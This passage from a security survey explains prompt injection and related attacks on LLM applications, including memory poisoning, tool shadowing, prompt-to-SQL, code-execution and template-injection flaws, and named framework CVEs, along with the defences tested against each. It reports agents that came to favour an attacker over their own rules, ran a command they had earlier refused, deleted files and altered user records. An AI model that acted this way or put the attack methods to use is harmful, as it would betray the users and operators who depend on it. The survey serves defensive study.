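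An attacker might also write to memory without going through the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario for this, which they constructed by analogy with documented attacks and did not test. It relies on *cross-site request forgery*, an old web flaw in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the visitor's login cookie. The other site then accepts the request as the visitor's own, unless it checks where the request came from or requires a secret token that the malicious page doesn't have.

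In the scenario, the other site is the service that stores the assistant's memory, and the forged request saves a note there with a false address for an institution's payments. No model has read anything yet. When the user asks for payment instructions in a later session, the application retrieves the note, and the model may give the attacker's address as the verified one.

An ordinary forged request usually takes effect when the site processes it. Here the harm comes later, in a conversation that seems unrelated to the malicious page, which would make the cause hard to trace. The first remedy is the conventional one of having the memory service verify that each request really comes from the user. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also want applications to record where every note came from, ask the user before saving an important one, and prevent notes from deciding matters such as payments.

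Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a demonstration in which messages had a delayed effect on a working agent, OpenClaw. A user with no special privileges sent the agent a series of ordinary messages through the chat service Discord. Its long-term memory gradually filled with notes that it treated as reliable, until it prioritized that user's requests over its own rules. It then ran a command it had refused before the notes built up, a supposed system update that gave the user remote control of the machine.

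Check Point Research seems to draw too sharp a distinction when it concludes that the attack was a slow rewriting of memory and not a prompt-injection trick. Untrusted text in the context still made the model depart from its instructions, though the text had accumulated over many messages and came back as the agent's own notes. Testing a single suspicious message can falsely reassure testers, because in the demonstration the last message failed on its own but worked after the others.

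### What the planted text changes

The channel an attacker uses determines which label the text carries and when the model reads it. The wording affects how the model misreads the situation, and attackers have several options besides a direct command.

Plain orders are nonetheless common. The attacker words the text as though it came from the developer, the user or someone else the model should obey. In one message typed into TicketOracle's chat box, the attacker claimed the authority of the company's engineers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections in their collection were attempts to replace the model's task outright. That figure partly reflects their search method. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of known attacks, most of which are orders of this sort, so they would rarely have found text that misled a model more subtly.

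An attacker can also leave the developer's rules in place and misstate what they permit. In the stricter version of TicketOracle, the developer's instructions listed the web addresses that the assistant could fetch and told it to refuse all others. The planted review included a fake announcement that an internal administrative address had been added to the list. A model that treated the announcement as genuine could fetch the address while appearing to follow the developer's rule. Llama 3.3 70B fetched the address in all ten trials, and the other six models did so in none.

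The same Llama model had obeyed a planted review in six of ten trials without the list of permitted addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian infer that the stricter instructions made the attack more effective on this model. However, they also added the fake announcement to the review when they tested the stricter instructions, so the announcement may explain the rise. The ten trials also ran one after another in a single conversation, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate attempts.

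Other attacks need only a false claim, not an instruction. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with and without a short note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source" but gave no instructions. In seven of the models, the note flipped 45 to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

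Any note might distract a model, so Kumar and Chopra kept the wrong answer fixed and varied how the note described its source. In all five open-weight models they tested this way, a note worded as a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and one attributed to a "verified source" changed the most. Attributing the same wrong answers to a user who claimed to be an expert had a smaller effect in most of the models. Training a model not to give in to its users may therefore do little to protect it from a false claim about a source.

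Part of the effect seems to depend on how the model internally represents where a claim came from. In three models, Kumar and Chopra kept the prompt the same but shifted the hidden states from the pattern for a source's claim towards the pattern for a user's claim. This removed 55 to 61% of the difference in influence between the two kinds of claim, although the shift may have changed more than the attribution.

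Kumar and Chopra tested only single questions with short answers, not whether a false fact would change what an agent does next. Leong's simulated trials suggest that it can, since all ten models there often deleted files after a casual note that only gave a reason for doing so. The false payment address in the forged-memory scenario is also a claim rather than an instruction, so a filter that searches for instructions would miss it. Training models to distrust every source would not solve the problem, because applications fetch documents so that the model can correct its mistakes. Kumar and Chopra suggest testing both whether models reject false claims and whether they still use true ones.

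Lastly, an attacker can change what a trusted tool appears to be for. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another adding tool. In the adding tool's description, the attacker falsely stated that the email tool had to send all messages to one particular address for technical reasons, and that they would be forwarded from there to their real recipients. When the user asked to email someone else, the model sent the message to that address, which belonged to the attacker.

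Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*. The email tool's code was intact, and the model didn't need to call the adding tool. The changed recipient appeared in the interaction log only in the arguments of the email tool call. A security reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the email server, because the fault lay in putting descriptions from two unrelated developers into one context and letting either developer describe the other's tools.

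### Attacks found in the wild

In 2026, researchers reported several searches for real attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates. The researchers also judged each injection's aim. Some had more than one, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

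| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these people probably wouldn't consider themselves attackers. They want to keep crawlers off their pages or catch bots that fill in forms. Even in the disruptive group, the usual request was for garbage such as random numbers, although 157 injections asked for commands, some of them destructive.

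In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion, attempts to deter crawlers, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google did not find significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish totals, so the rise could represent few pages.

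The two searches support each other less than they seem to, because they drew on the same archive and both began with known phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, so neither search could have found a poisoned note in an assistant's memory or a malicious email in a private inbox.

Microsoft's search did cover email. Over 60 days, it found 50 different prompts in links to AI assistants that tried to plant a promotional note in the assistant's memory. They came from 31 legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Some probably used free tools made for the purpose, one marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot.

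Check Point Research reported in July 2026 that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Because attacks hidden in documents and web pages tend to be long, the company takes this as a sign that indirect prompt injection is becoming a practical threat. That is plausible, but the figures come from the company's own monitoring, and it sells defences against these attacks. A detection is also only a flagged prompt, which may be a failed attack or a false alarm. According to the same report, prompts in general grew longer as agents began to take in whole documents, and longer prompts give a detector more text to flag by mistake.

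The report also states that the most common goal in the attacks Check Point reviewed in late 2025 was to extract an application's system prompt. Khodayari and colleagues found only nine injections on the web with that aim. The difference is probably because someone typing into a chat box can read the reply, while the owner of a web page usually never sees what a model wrote after reading it.

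## When the application runs queries or code the model wrote

Some applications run whole programs that the model writes. The owner of the shop might ask an assistant which products sold best in March, and then how many of the buyers came back. No developer can prepare a query for every such question, so the application has the model write one in SQL, or write a few lines of Python to analyse a spreadsheet. But a misled model can then do anything that the database or the Python interpreter allows the application to do.

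### From a question to a query

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) coined the term *prompt-to-SQL injection* for attacks that make a model write a harmful database query. They built a small job marketplace with a chatbot that answers questions from a table of users and a table of job adverts. The chatbot ran on LangChain, a popular library of code for connecting models to other software.

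An earlier version of the study, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, traces how the chatbot answers a user who asks for the five highest-paying jobs in London. LangChain inserts the question and the names of the tables and columns into a prompt template. The template contains an instruction to act as a database expert and a form with four fields: the question, the query, the query's result and the answer. The model fills in the query, and LangChain stops it there because it would otherwise go on to make up a result. LangChain then extracts the query, runs it on the database, adds the real result to the form and sends everything back to the model, which fills in the answer.

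The application extracts the query and runs it without checking it. The chatbot's database account also had permission to read and change every table, so the database would accept any query. Pedro and colleagues admit that this setup was naive, but it let them measure how well the model would protect the data on its own.

A parameterised query can't supply the missing check, because here the model writes the query's structure and not only a value. A harmful query from the model is ordinary, valid SQL, so conventional SQL injection tools have nothing to flag. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian agree that parameterised queries are insufficient once the model writes the query itself, though still necessary wherever a user's value goes into a query.

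### Attacks typed into the chat

Pedro and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and repeated each attack 20 times. With LangChain's default template, the chatbot wrote any query a user asked for, whether the request was in SQL or plain English. Every time, it deleted the table of users, changed someone's phone number and listed everybody's contact details. This barely counts as prompt injection, since the template had no rule against these queries.

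The researchers then added rules to the template, including one against any request that would modify the database. A direct request to ignore this rule failed, but a longer message that exploited the template's layout worked in every attempt. The model tends to continue a template in the way the preceding text suggests, and the attacker controls part of that text.

Another rule gave the model the logged-in user's ID and instructed it to return only that user's data. This worked when user 1 asked for user 2's email address, because the model wrote a query for records belonging to both users at once and the database found none. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model left out the condition that had protected user 2's data. The rule failed because it relied on the model to include that condition, which the database would then have enforced.

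### The poisoned job advert

An attacker who can post a job doesn't need to use the chatbot. Like the planted concert review in TicketOracle, the planted job description has no effect until someone else asks a question, in this case about vacancies. The model writes a correct query, the database returns the planted description among the others, and the model reads it while writing the answer.

In one test, the planted text was meant to make the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. The attack worked every time when the chatbot could run only one query per question, a setup LangChain calls a *chain*. It worked 60% of the time in the *agent* version, which can run several queries in a row. When the attack failed, the chatbot either left the advert out or listed it with the rest.

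The agent version also allows a worse attack. Pedro and colleagues planted an advert that led the agent to replace another user's email address with the attacker's, then answer the original question about jobs as normal. The attacker could then take over that user's account through the password-recovery page. The person who had asked about jobs would have no reason to suspect that their question had set off the change.

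Pedro and colleagues also tested six other models of the time. Five of the seven were reliable enough to run both versions of the chatbot, and the attacks worked on all five, though the last attack worked imperfectly on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. These two changed the email address, but then either mentioned the change in the answer or kept repeating the update without answering. Pedro and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions, not to any detection of the attack. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack and required the most elaborate prompts.

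To find out whether real software had the same flaws, Pedro and colleagues installed five open-source applications in isolation and hired two security analysts to attack them, with at most three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and type of attack. A small model that the researchers had trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11, nine of them against GPT-3.5.

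In Dataherald, one of the five, the application's own code blocked any query that writes to the database. Attacks that delete or change data therefore could not work there, whatever the model wrote, but a poisoned record could still make its answers false.

### What the four defences stopped

Pedro and colleagues added four defences to LangChain. *Query checking* parses the model's queries and allows only those that read data. *Query rewriting* replaces a sensitive table with a version containing only the rows the current user may see. If a query requests every email address, the database returns only the user's own. This is the same condition as in the template's rule, but ordinary software adds it, so the model can't leave it out. *Preloading* puts the user's own data into the prompt so that the model needs to query the database less, though this suits only small amounts of data. A *guard*,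 which is a second model, inspects the result of each query before the first model reads it.

| Defence | Chat user changes data | Chat user reads others' data | Poisoned record falsifies an answer | Poisoned record changes data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Stopped | – | – | Stopped |
| Query rewriting | – | Stopped | – | – |
| Preloading | – | Stopped | – | – |
| Guard | – | – | Stopped | Stopped |

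Only the guard helped against the falsified answer. In that attack, the harm comes from text in the query's result. The question is benign and the query is correct, so a defence that checks the query finds nothing wrong.

The guard is also the least certain of the four. Its performance depended heavily on its setup. With GPT-3.5 as the guard, it caught 55% of the analysts' 60 indirect attacks when it saw only the query result, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and all of them when it had to write a thought about the result first. On a larger set of 1,120 attacks, it caught 99.55%, and it raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But many of the 1,120 were machine-written variations on the analysts' prompts, and nobody had written them to get past this guard. The guard is a language model reading an attacker's text, so a targeted attack might mislead it too, as Pedro and colleagues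 acknowledge.

Checking and rewriting take under two milliseconds each and do not depend on a model's judgement, so they are the better choice where they apply. Even so, Pedro and colleagues first advise developers to use parameterised queries or fixed functions instead of letting the model write SQL. That advice is easy to follow for the customer asking about an order, but the owner with a new question about sales every morning would lose most of what made the assistant useful.

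### Python in place of SQL

A database query can at worst damage or reveal what the database account can reach. Python code can open files, contact other machines and start programs. An attacker who controls the code has *remote code execution*, the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

Frameworks began running Python written by models because models were poor at arithmetic. A model asked for the average of a column with ten thousand rows may guess, but it can write a program that calculates the answer. The framework sends the model the question, receives the program, runs it and returns the output. As with SQL, the application needs to check the program before running it, or at least run it in a sandbox.

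*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Tong Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents LLMSmith, a tool that searches frameworks for this flaw. LLMSmith examines source code without running it, a method called *static analysis*, to find *call chains* in which one function calls another until the last one executes code. A chain is dangerous if the first function accepts a user's text, the chain involves a model, and the last function executes either the model's output or the user's text.

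In one LangChain call chain, a function for asking questions about a spreadsheet file calls a second function, in another file, that handles tables in general. The second function sets up an agent with a Python tool, which passes the model's code to `exec`, Python's built-in function for running text as a program. A developer who uses the first function may never open the file that contains `exec`, and could easily build a public website on that function without realising that visitors can influence the code that runs on the server.

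LLMSmith extracted 51 such chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, with a false-positive rate of 13.7%. After testing which ones an attacker could exploit, Tong Liu and colleagues reported 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. Thirteen received a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and six of those scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

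Tong Liu and colleagues then looked for applications built on the vulnerable functions by searching public code for calls to them and app markets for products with similar descriptions. This gave them 51 applications to test. The tests had to allow for hallucination, because a model can print convincing output for a program that never ran. The researchers exploited 17 of the applications, achieving remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one.

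A third is a high share, but it is a poor guide to how common the flaw was among applications in general, because the researchers picked these 51 for their likely weakness. The other 34 were not necessarily well designed, since some attacks may have failed because the model happened to refuse or the server had no network access.

### Vanna.AI and the chart

In June 2024, JFrog published a flaw in the chart-drawing code of Vanna.AI, a Python library that turns questions into SQL. JFrog's researchers had expected to find a way to inject SQL, but this flaw was worse, and it came from a feature that few people would think of as dangerous.

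After running a query, Vanna.AI by default made a second request to the model for Python code to plot the result. It built the prompt from the user's question, the SQL query and a description of the result's columns, then passed the model's reply to `exec`. Anyone who could ask a question in an application with charts enabled could try to influence the Python code that its server would run.

A crude attempt failed because the model abandoned the SQL as instructed and replied with a joke, which the database rejected as a syntax error, so no chart code ran. But JFrog found that a valid, read-only query could carry the attacker's instructions into the second prompt, where they altered the plotting code. As a demonstration, the researchers had the server list the files in its current directory. Query checking of the kind Pedro and colleagues built would have allowed that query, since it changes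 nothing in the database.

Vanna.AI also placed the user's question inside the *system* message of the charting prompt, so even a model that perfectly ranked its sources by trust would have received the attacker's words under the most trusted label.

Tong Liu found the same flaw independently and reported it through Huntr, a bug bounty platform. The flaw therefore has two identifiers, CVE-2024-5565 for JFrog's report and CVE-2024-5826 for Liu's, so the number of CVEs can exceed the number of flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.8 and attributes the flaw to the failure to run the model's code in a sandbox (a confined environment). JFrog emphasized developers' misplaced trust in prompt instructions more. INCIBE's diagnosis is more useful to developers because instructions can fail in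 many ways, and a sandbox limits what the code can do however they fail.

Vanna.AI's maintainer responded with a hardening guide, which left developers using the library responsible for protecting their own applications. Tong Liu and colleagues suggest that framework maintainers were reluctant to build in a sandbox partly because conventional sandboxes are bulky and strict limits can break the features that people install the framework for.

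### When the reply becomes the template

Websites often produce pages and emails from *templates*, which are texts with gaps for the software to fill. In Jinja2, a common template engine for Python, double curly braces mark a gap. The engine evaluates the text between them as an expression, so a gap can contain a customer's name or a small calculation. An attacker who can write the template can write these expressions, and in some configurations an expression can access the operating system. Security engineers call this *server-side template injection*.

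Fengyu Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found a case in which the template came from a model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, who explain it in detail, show that the agent handed the model's entire reply to Jinja2 with a line equivalent to

`from_string(response).render()`

The engine treated the reply as a template and evaluated any expressions in it. An attacker could run commands on the server by getting the model to include template syntax in its reply. The model only had to repeat text, which looks much less alarming than writing a destructive program.

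This flaw has a cleaner remedy than the SQL one when the application needs only the model's words. The developer writes the template and passes the reply in as a value:

`from_string("Dear customer, {{ reply }}").render(reply=response)`

Jinja2 now prints the reply unchanged, including any curly braces. This protects templates as parameterised queries protect SQL, but the application must still neutralise any browser code in a reply that goes to a web page. The remedy doesn't suit components built to fill in templates that users supply, such as the one used in the attack that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian described. Those components need an engine that limits the expressions a template can use.

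Fengyu Liu and colleagues describe template injection as one of several *taint-style* flaws. The term comes from a long-standing way of analysing software, which marks all outside data as tainted, follows it through the program, and reports a flaw if it reaches a sink without adequate checks. In an agent, the taint passes through the model. Their tool, AgentFuzz, looks for such flaws by *fuzzing*, that is, running a program on many generated inputs and watching what happens.

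Ordinary fuzzers flip bits or swap characters, which is of little use when the input is a request in English. AgentFuzz finds call chains that end in a sink. A language model reads the names of the functions and classes in each chain, which usually reveal their purpose, and writes a request that should make the agent run that chain. AgentFuzz sends the request, records how close the agent came to the sink, and keeps the most promising requests. It then rewrites them to steer the agent to the right function or to satisfy a condition in the code, until it triggers the flaw or stops.

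The researchers ran it on 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them. All 34 were exploitable, and 23 had received CVEs by the time of publication. One, since patched, was in a tool for searching documents with a permission check. The tool ran part of its search text as Python, which gave attackers control of the server.

Fengyu Liu and colleagues also report that AgentFuzz was 33 times as precise as LLMSmith, which implies that only about 3% of LLMSmith's reports were correct. That seems inconsistent with the 13.7% false-positive rate in LLMSmith's own evaluation, but the two figures probably measure different things. LLMSmith's evaluation checks whether a call chain in a framework is real, whereas the comparison counts every chain as a reported vulnerability and leaves out the testing that Tong Liu and colleagues did next.

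### What has changed since the early studies

In their April 2026 TicketOracle tests, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those in the first prompt-to-SQL study, from 2023. The techniques failed on the newer models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Simply telling a model to disregard its instructions no longer worked reliably. A developer who read only the 2023 results would greatly overestimate how readily a current model deletes a table.

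The finding is limited because the TicketOracle tests were about a different attack, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not try to refine the old prompts once they had failed. In the same study, five of the seven models still fetched forbidden internal addresses on request when the developer's instructions didn't rule it out. Pedro and colleagues also could not get GPT-4 to carry out the email-changing attack in the early version of their study, but they could in the final version. They may have used a different version of the model or tried harder, but either way the first failure had not shown that the attack was impossible.

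Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Words Become SQL*, therefore treat a model's resistance as incidental, not as a defence to rely on. They note that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare. Companies may be keeping quiet about such attacks, or the applications may still be too new to have attracted many. But the flaws keep appearing. The article cites three CVEs in frameworks that ran model-written SQL with little filtering, the latest from 2025, and cases where attackers got around supposedly read-only tools.

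The largest search so far suggests that generated code is a more common problem than generated queries. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues (April 2026), presents a static analysis tool that treats every model output as tainted and uses a language model to discard false alarms, such as cases where the prompt is fixed and no user can influence it. Across 4,772 public repositories, the tool reported 101 paths from a model's output to a sink, in 75 projects. Of those paths, 74 led to code or command execution, 15 to reading or writing files, nine to network requests, two to sending email and one to SQL.

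Applications that let models write queries may be more common than the lone SQL path suggests. Pedro and colleagues searched GitHub for three ready-made components that do this and got more than 1,100 matches, though some repositories may have been counted twice. A scanner may miss an application that uses such a component because the application's own code may contain no database call.

Not all of the 101 paths are proven vulnerabilities. Developers had confirmed seven and fixed five when He and colleagues published, and many of the rest may be unconfirmed because nobody maintains the project any more. The tool also misses some flaws. It found 27 of the 35 known vulnerabilities in a test set, compared with 17 for LLMSmith and seven for AgentFuzz. AgentFuzz, which had made no false reports in its own evaluation, scored low largely because it has to run each application and often could not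 set up a working copy automatically.

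## When a value chosen by the model reaches an unsafe function

If developers follow Pedro and colleagues' advice and give the model fixed functions to call, the model supplies only a value, such as a city or a file name. This is much safer, because a model that can only name a city can't delete a table. But the function may still handle that value unsafely, and security researchers have found such flaws in some of the most widely used agent frameworks.

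### The hotel search

In May 2026, Microsoft described two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for agents. Both have since been fixed. One, CVE-2026-26030, was in the Python version, and Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it on a small agent that finds hotels.

The agent has a tool called `search_hotels`, which takes a city. When a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model outputs a tool call with `Paris` as the argument. The search plugin discards the hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by how closely their descriptions match the request in meaning.

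The fault was in the first of these steps. To filter the hotels, Semantic Kernel inserted the city into a line of Python,

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

and passed the line to `eval`, a built-in function that evaluates text as a Python expression. The word `lambda` introduces a small unnamed function, in this case one that takes a hotel `x` and tests whether its city is Paris. Only the quotation marks separated the city from the code around it, and the framework did not check whether the value contained quotation marks of its own. A value that did would end the string early, and Python would treat the rest as part of the program. An innocent search for hotels in L'Aquila, in Italy, should have been enough to break the line.

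This is SQL injection with Python in place of SQL. OpenAI's strict mode, which makes a tool call match its schema, would not have helped, because the attacker's value is a string, as the schema requires.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a way to inject prompts, directly or indirectly, and an agent whose search plugin used the default filter with Semantic Kernel's in-memory store, which keeps documents in the program's working memory. A developer could meet the second condition without making any unusual choice. GitLab's February advisory, *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), suggests avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround.

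In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt made the agent open the calculator program on its host machine. A real attacker would have run a harmful program instead.

Microsoft writes that the model was "behaving exactly as designed" and that the fault lay in the code that trusted its output. That is right if the attacker types the request. The attacker asks for hotels and gives a malicious string as the city name, and the model passes it on without misreading anything. If the text comes from a web page or a stored review, the model has also mistaken an outsider's words for the user's request, and a better model might avoid that mistake. In both cases, the attacker can use ordinary language to reach, through the model, a function they couldn't otherwise call. Microsoft did not report how often the attack worked, or compare models.

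### Forbidden names and permitted forms

Semantic Kernel's developers had added a check because the line might contain hostile code. The check parsed the line into a *syntax tree*, which represents how the parts of a program fit together, and rejected anything other than a single `lambda` expression. It also rejected the line if the tree contained names that can lead to arbitrary code, such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`. If the line passed, the framework ran it with Python's built-in functions removed.

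Microsoft's researchers bypassed all of these defenses. The list of forbidden names omitted several that give code the same abilities. The test for a `lambda` expression checked only the outer form of the line, which hostile code can also take. Removing the built-in functions made no difference, because Python code can reach the operating system in other ways.

Adding the missing names would have stopped that attack. But a list of forbidden names works only if its author has thought of every dangerous route, and nobody can be confident of that in a language as flexible as Python. An *allow-list*, which states what is permitted, takes much less foresight because a hotel filter needs so little. Omissions from an allow-list are also easier to notice, because a legitimate filter stops working and somebody complains. A gap in a list of forbidden names can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

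The fix, in version 1.39.4, relies mainly on allow-lists. The line may contain only safe constructs such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values. It may call only approved functions, and the only name that can stand alone is the `lambda` expression's own parameter, `x` in the hotel search. A list of forbidden attributes remains as an extra layer of defense.

These layers stop a value from running commands, but by themselves they would not stop it from altering the filter. They permit comparisons and boolean logic, which might be enough to make the condition true for every record. That hardly matters for a public list of hotels, but it would matter for a filter that kept each customer's records separate. The closest equivalent to a parameterised query would be to compare the two city names in ordinary code, without evaluating any text.

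Upgrading also doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw beforehand. Microsoft advises reviewing activity on the machine itself from the whole period a vulnerable version was installed, looking for signs such as an agent's process unexpectedly starting a command line.

### A file-transfer function offered by mistake

The other Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker escape a sandbox without finding a weakness in the sandbox itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates its severity 9.9 out of 10.

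Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs Python code in an isolated sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. Code in the sandbox can't touch the *host*, the machine that runs the agent. The plugin also has upload and download functions, which run on the host and move files in and out of the sandbox. In the framework's .NET version, someone had accidentally marked the download function with `[KernelFunction]`, a label that makes the framework offer a function to the model as a tool, along with a schema of its arguments.

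One argument was the path for saving the file on the host, and the function did not restrict it. This was tolerable while only the developer's code called the function, because the developer chose the path. With the label in place, the model chose the path, so anyone who could mislead the model could choose it too. An attacker could have the model create a harmful program inside the sandbox, where it was no danger to the host, and then save it to a host folder whose contents Windows runs at the next sign-in.

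Microsoft's main fix was to remove the label from the download function, so the framework no longer offers the function to the model. Developers' own code can still call it. The model might still be misled into creating the harmful program, but the fix broke the attack chain because the program had no other way out of the sandbox.

Microsoft also added a check for developers who call the function themselves. It works out where a path leads before testing whether the destination is in a permitted directory, because a path can begin in a permitted directory and contain steps that lead back out of it. For developers who couldn't upgrade, OSV recommends a filter that inspects the path in each of the model's calls before the function runs.

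The upload function had the opposite weakness in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so a misled model could copy private files, such as keys to other machines, into the sandbox. Microsoft calls the protections it added for uploads "opt-in", which suggests that developers have to switch them on. The upload weakness may be why OSV lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected, although the OSV description mentions only .NET. Version 1.39.3 still had the hotel-search flaw, which Microsoft fixed in the next release.

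This attack relied on two conventional bugs, a missing check on where files could go and a misplaced label. The model filled in the path, which let outsiders influence a value that the function's design had left to the developer. Nothing like a parameterised query could have helped, because the path was an ordinary path and, unlike in the hotel search, no interpreter treated data as code.

### An agent that only has to open the page

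In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw in another of its own projects, AutoGen Studio, an interface for trying out agents on a developer's computer. Microsoft called the attack AutoJack.

AutoGen Studio could start MCP servers. It took the command for starting one from the web address of the incoming request and ran it without checking that the command had anything to do with MCP. The program's login check skipped the MCP addresses because its developers expected the MCP code to make its own check, which it didn't. The one remaining safeguard was a rule that accepted connections only from pages on the same computer.

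The researchers demonstrated the attack with an agent that summarises web pages. The user gave it the address of a hostile page, which the agent opened in a browser on the developer's computer. A script on the page then contacted AutoGen Studio, which started the calculator. The model only had to open the page, as the user had asked, and did not have to follow any instructions on it or choose the command.

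Microsoft's explanation of how the script satisfied the same-computer rule is not fully convincing. A browser normally reports the address of the page a script came from, whichever computer the browser is on, so a script from a page on the open internet should have failed the rule. But code that an agent runs outside a browser can report any address, so the rule gave weak protection in any case.

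In this attack the agent was a confused deputy, because it could reach a service on the developer's computer that the attacker could not. Training the model to resist injected instructions would have made little difference. Microsoft notes that its injection filter may catch text that steers an agent towards a hostile page, but not the script that runs once the page is open.

In the fixed version, AutoGen Studio receives the command in a separate request and stores it, so the later connection can refer to it only by a random identifier. The normal login check now covers the MCP addresses. The vulnerable code never reached a packaged release, so the flaw affected only developers who had built the program from its development branch. For other tools that start MCP servers, Microsoft recommends an allow-list of the programs they may run.

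### Data that passed for LangChain's own objects

LangChain, the library behind Pedro and colleagues' job-market chatbot, had a flaw in how it saved and reloaded data. Programs often *serialise* an object, converting it to text for storage or transmission, and later *deserialise* the text to rebuild the object. LangChain marks its own serialised objects with a reserved key, `lc`. When it reloads a set of named values that includes this key, it builds the object they describe. Otherwise, it treats the values as plain data.

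Ordinary data might contain the key too, so LangChain needed to *escape* such data, altering it during saving so that it could not be mistaken for an object during loading. LangChain did not do this until December 2025. The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, had existed for two and a half years. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found it, describes the bug as "the absence of code". The researcher had been studying the loading function, where the danger appears, but the missing step belonged in the saving function.

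The full advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) identifies the extra fields that accompany a model's reply as the most common attack route. Prompt injection can influence these fields, and LangChain saved and reloaded them in routine operations such as streaming. An application could therefore be at risk without loading a file from an outside source. Developers had little reason to distrust the reloaded text, because their own application had written it. Cyata counts 12 vulnerable routes in the advisory, including message history and caches.

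The clearest harm was that secrets could leak. One kind of LangChain object stands for a secret, and by default, rebuilding it fetched the value from the server's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The secret could leak if the rebuilt object went back into the model's context. Cyata also found a class of objects that contacted a network address as soon as LangChain built them, so an attacker could receive a secret without seeing any reply.

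It is less clear whether an attacker could also run code. On its page about the flaw, *CVE-2025-68664*, the software company Red Hat states that they could. Cyata, which studied the code more closely, found that code could run if the application later used a rebuilt Jinja2 template, but did not confirm any way to run code through loading alone. LangChain already limited which classes it would rebuild, and most of those did nothing harmful when built. Red Hat gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 8.2. The scores differ because only Red Hat counts the damage as reaching beyond the vulnerable component.

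The fix wraps any plain data that contains the reserved key, so that LangChain reloads it as data. By default, LangChain now also blocks Jinja2 templates, rebuilds only objects on a narrower allow-list, and no longer fetches secrets from the environment. These changes would limit the damage if someone found another missing escape. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

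In a January analysis, Microsoft (2026) calls the Python flaw a classic example of injection, with data and control signals not properly separated. The bug would have existed without a language model, since a user who controlled the right field could exploit it directly. The model added a less obvious route for attack, because developers rarely think of the fields around a reply as user input. It is uncertain how easily an attacker could use this route, since neither Cyata nor the advisory reports how often an injection got a model to produce the necessary structure.

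Yarden Porat, who reported the LangChain flaw, later examined other frameworks with Shahar Tal of Check Point. Callahan (2026) reports in *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* that they disclosed 11 vulnerabilities at the Black Hat security conference in August. These affected six frameworks, including CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit and LangChain itself. The flaws were of familiar kinds, such as unsafe deserialisation and file paths that lead outside their permitted directory. Google at first refused to classify the flaw in its kit as a bug.

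### A shell command with an extra ending

The MCP server aws-mcp-server lets a model manage resources in Amazon's cloud. One of its tools takes a command for Amazon's command-line program and runs it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025), a public record of a flaw in this tool, lists the developer alexei-led, not Amazon, as the server's publisher and credits Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk with finding the flaw.

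The flaw was *command injection*. A shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another. The server did not neutralize these characters in the model's text, so anyone who could add to that text could run a second command, even one that had nothing to do with Amazon's program.

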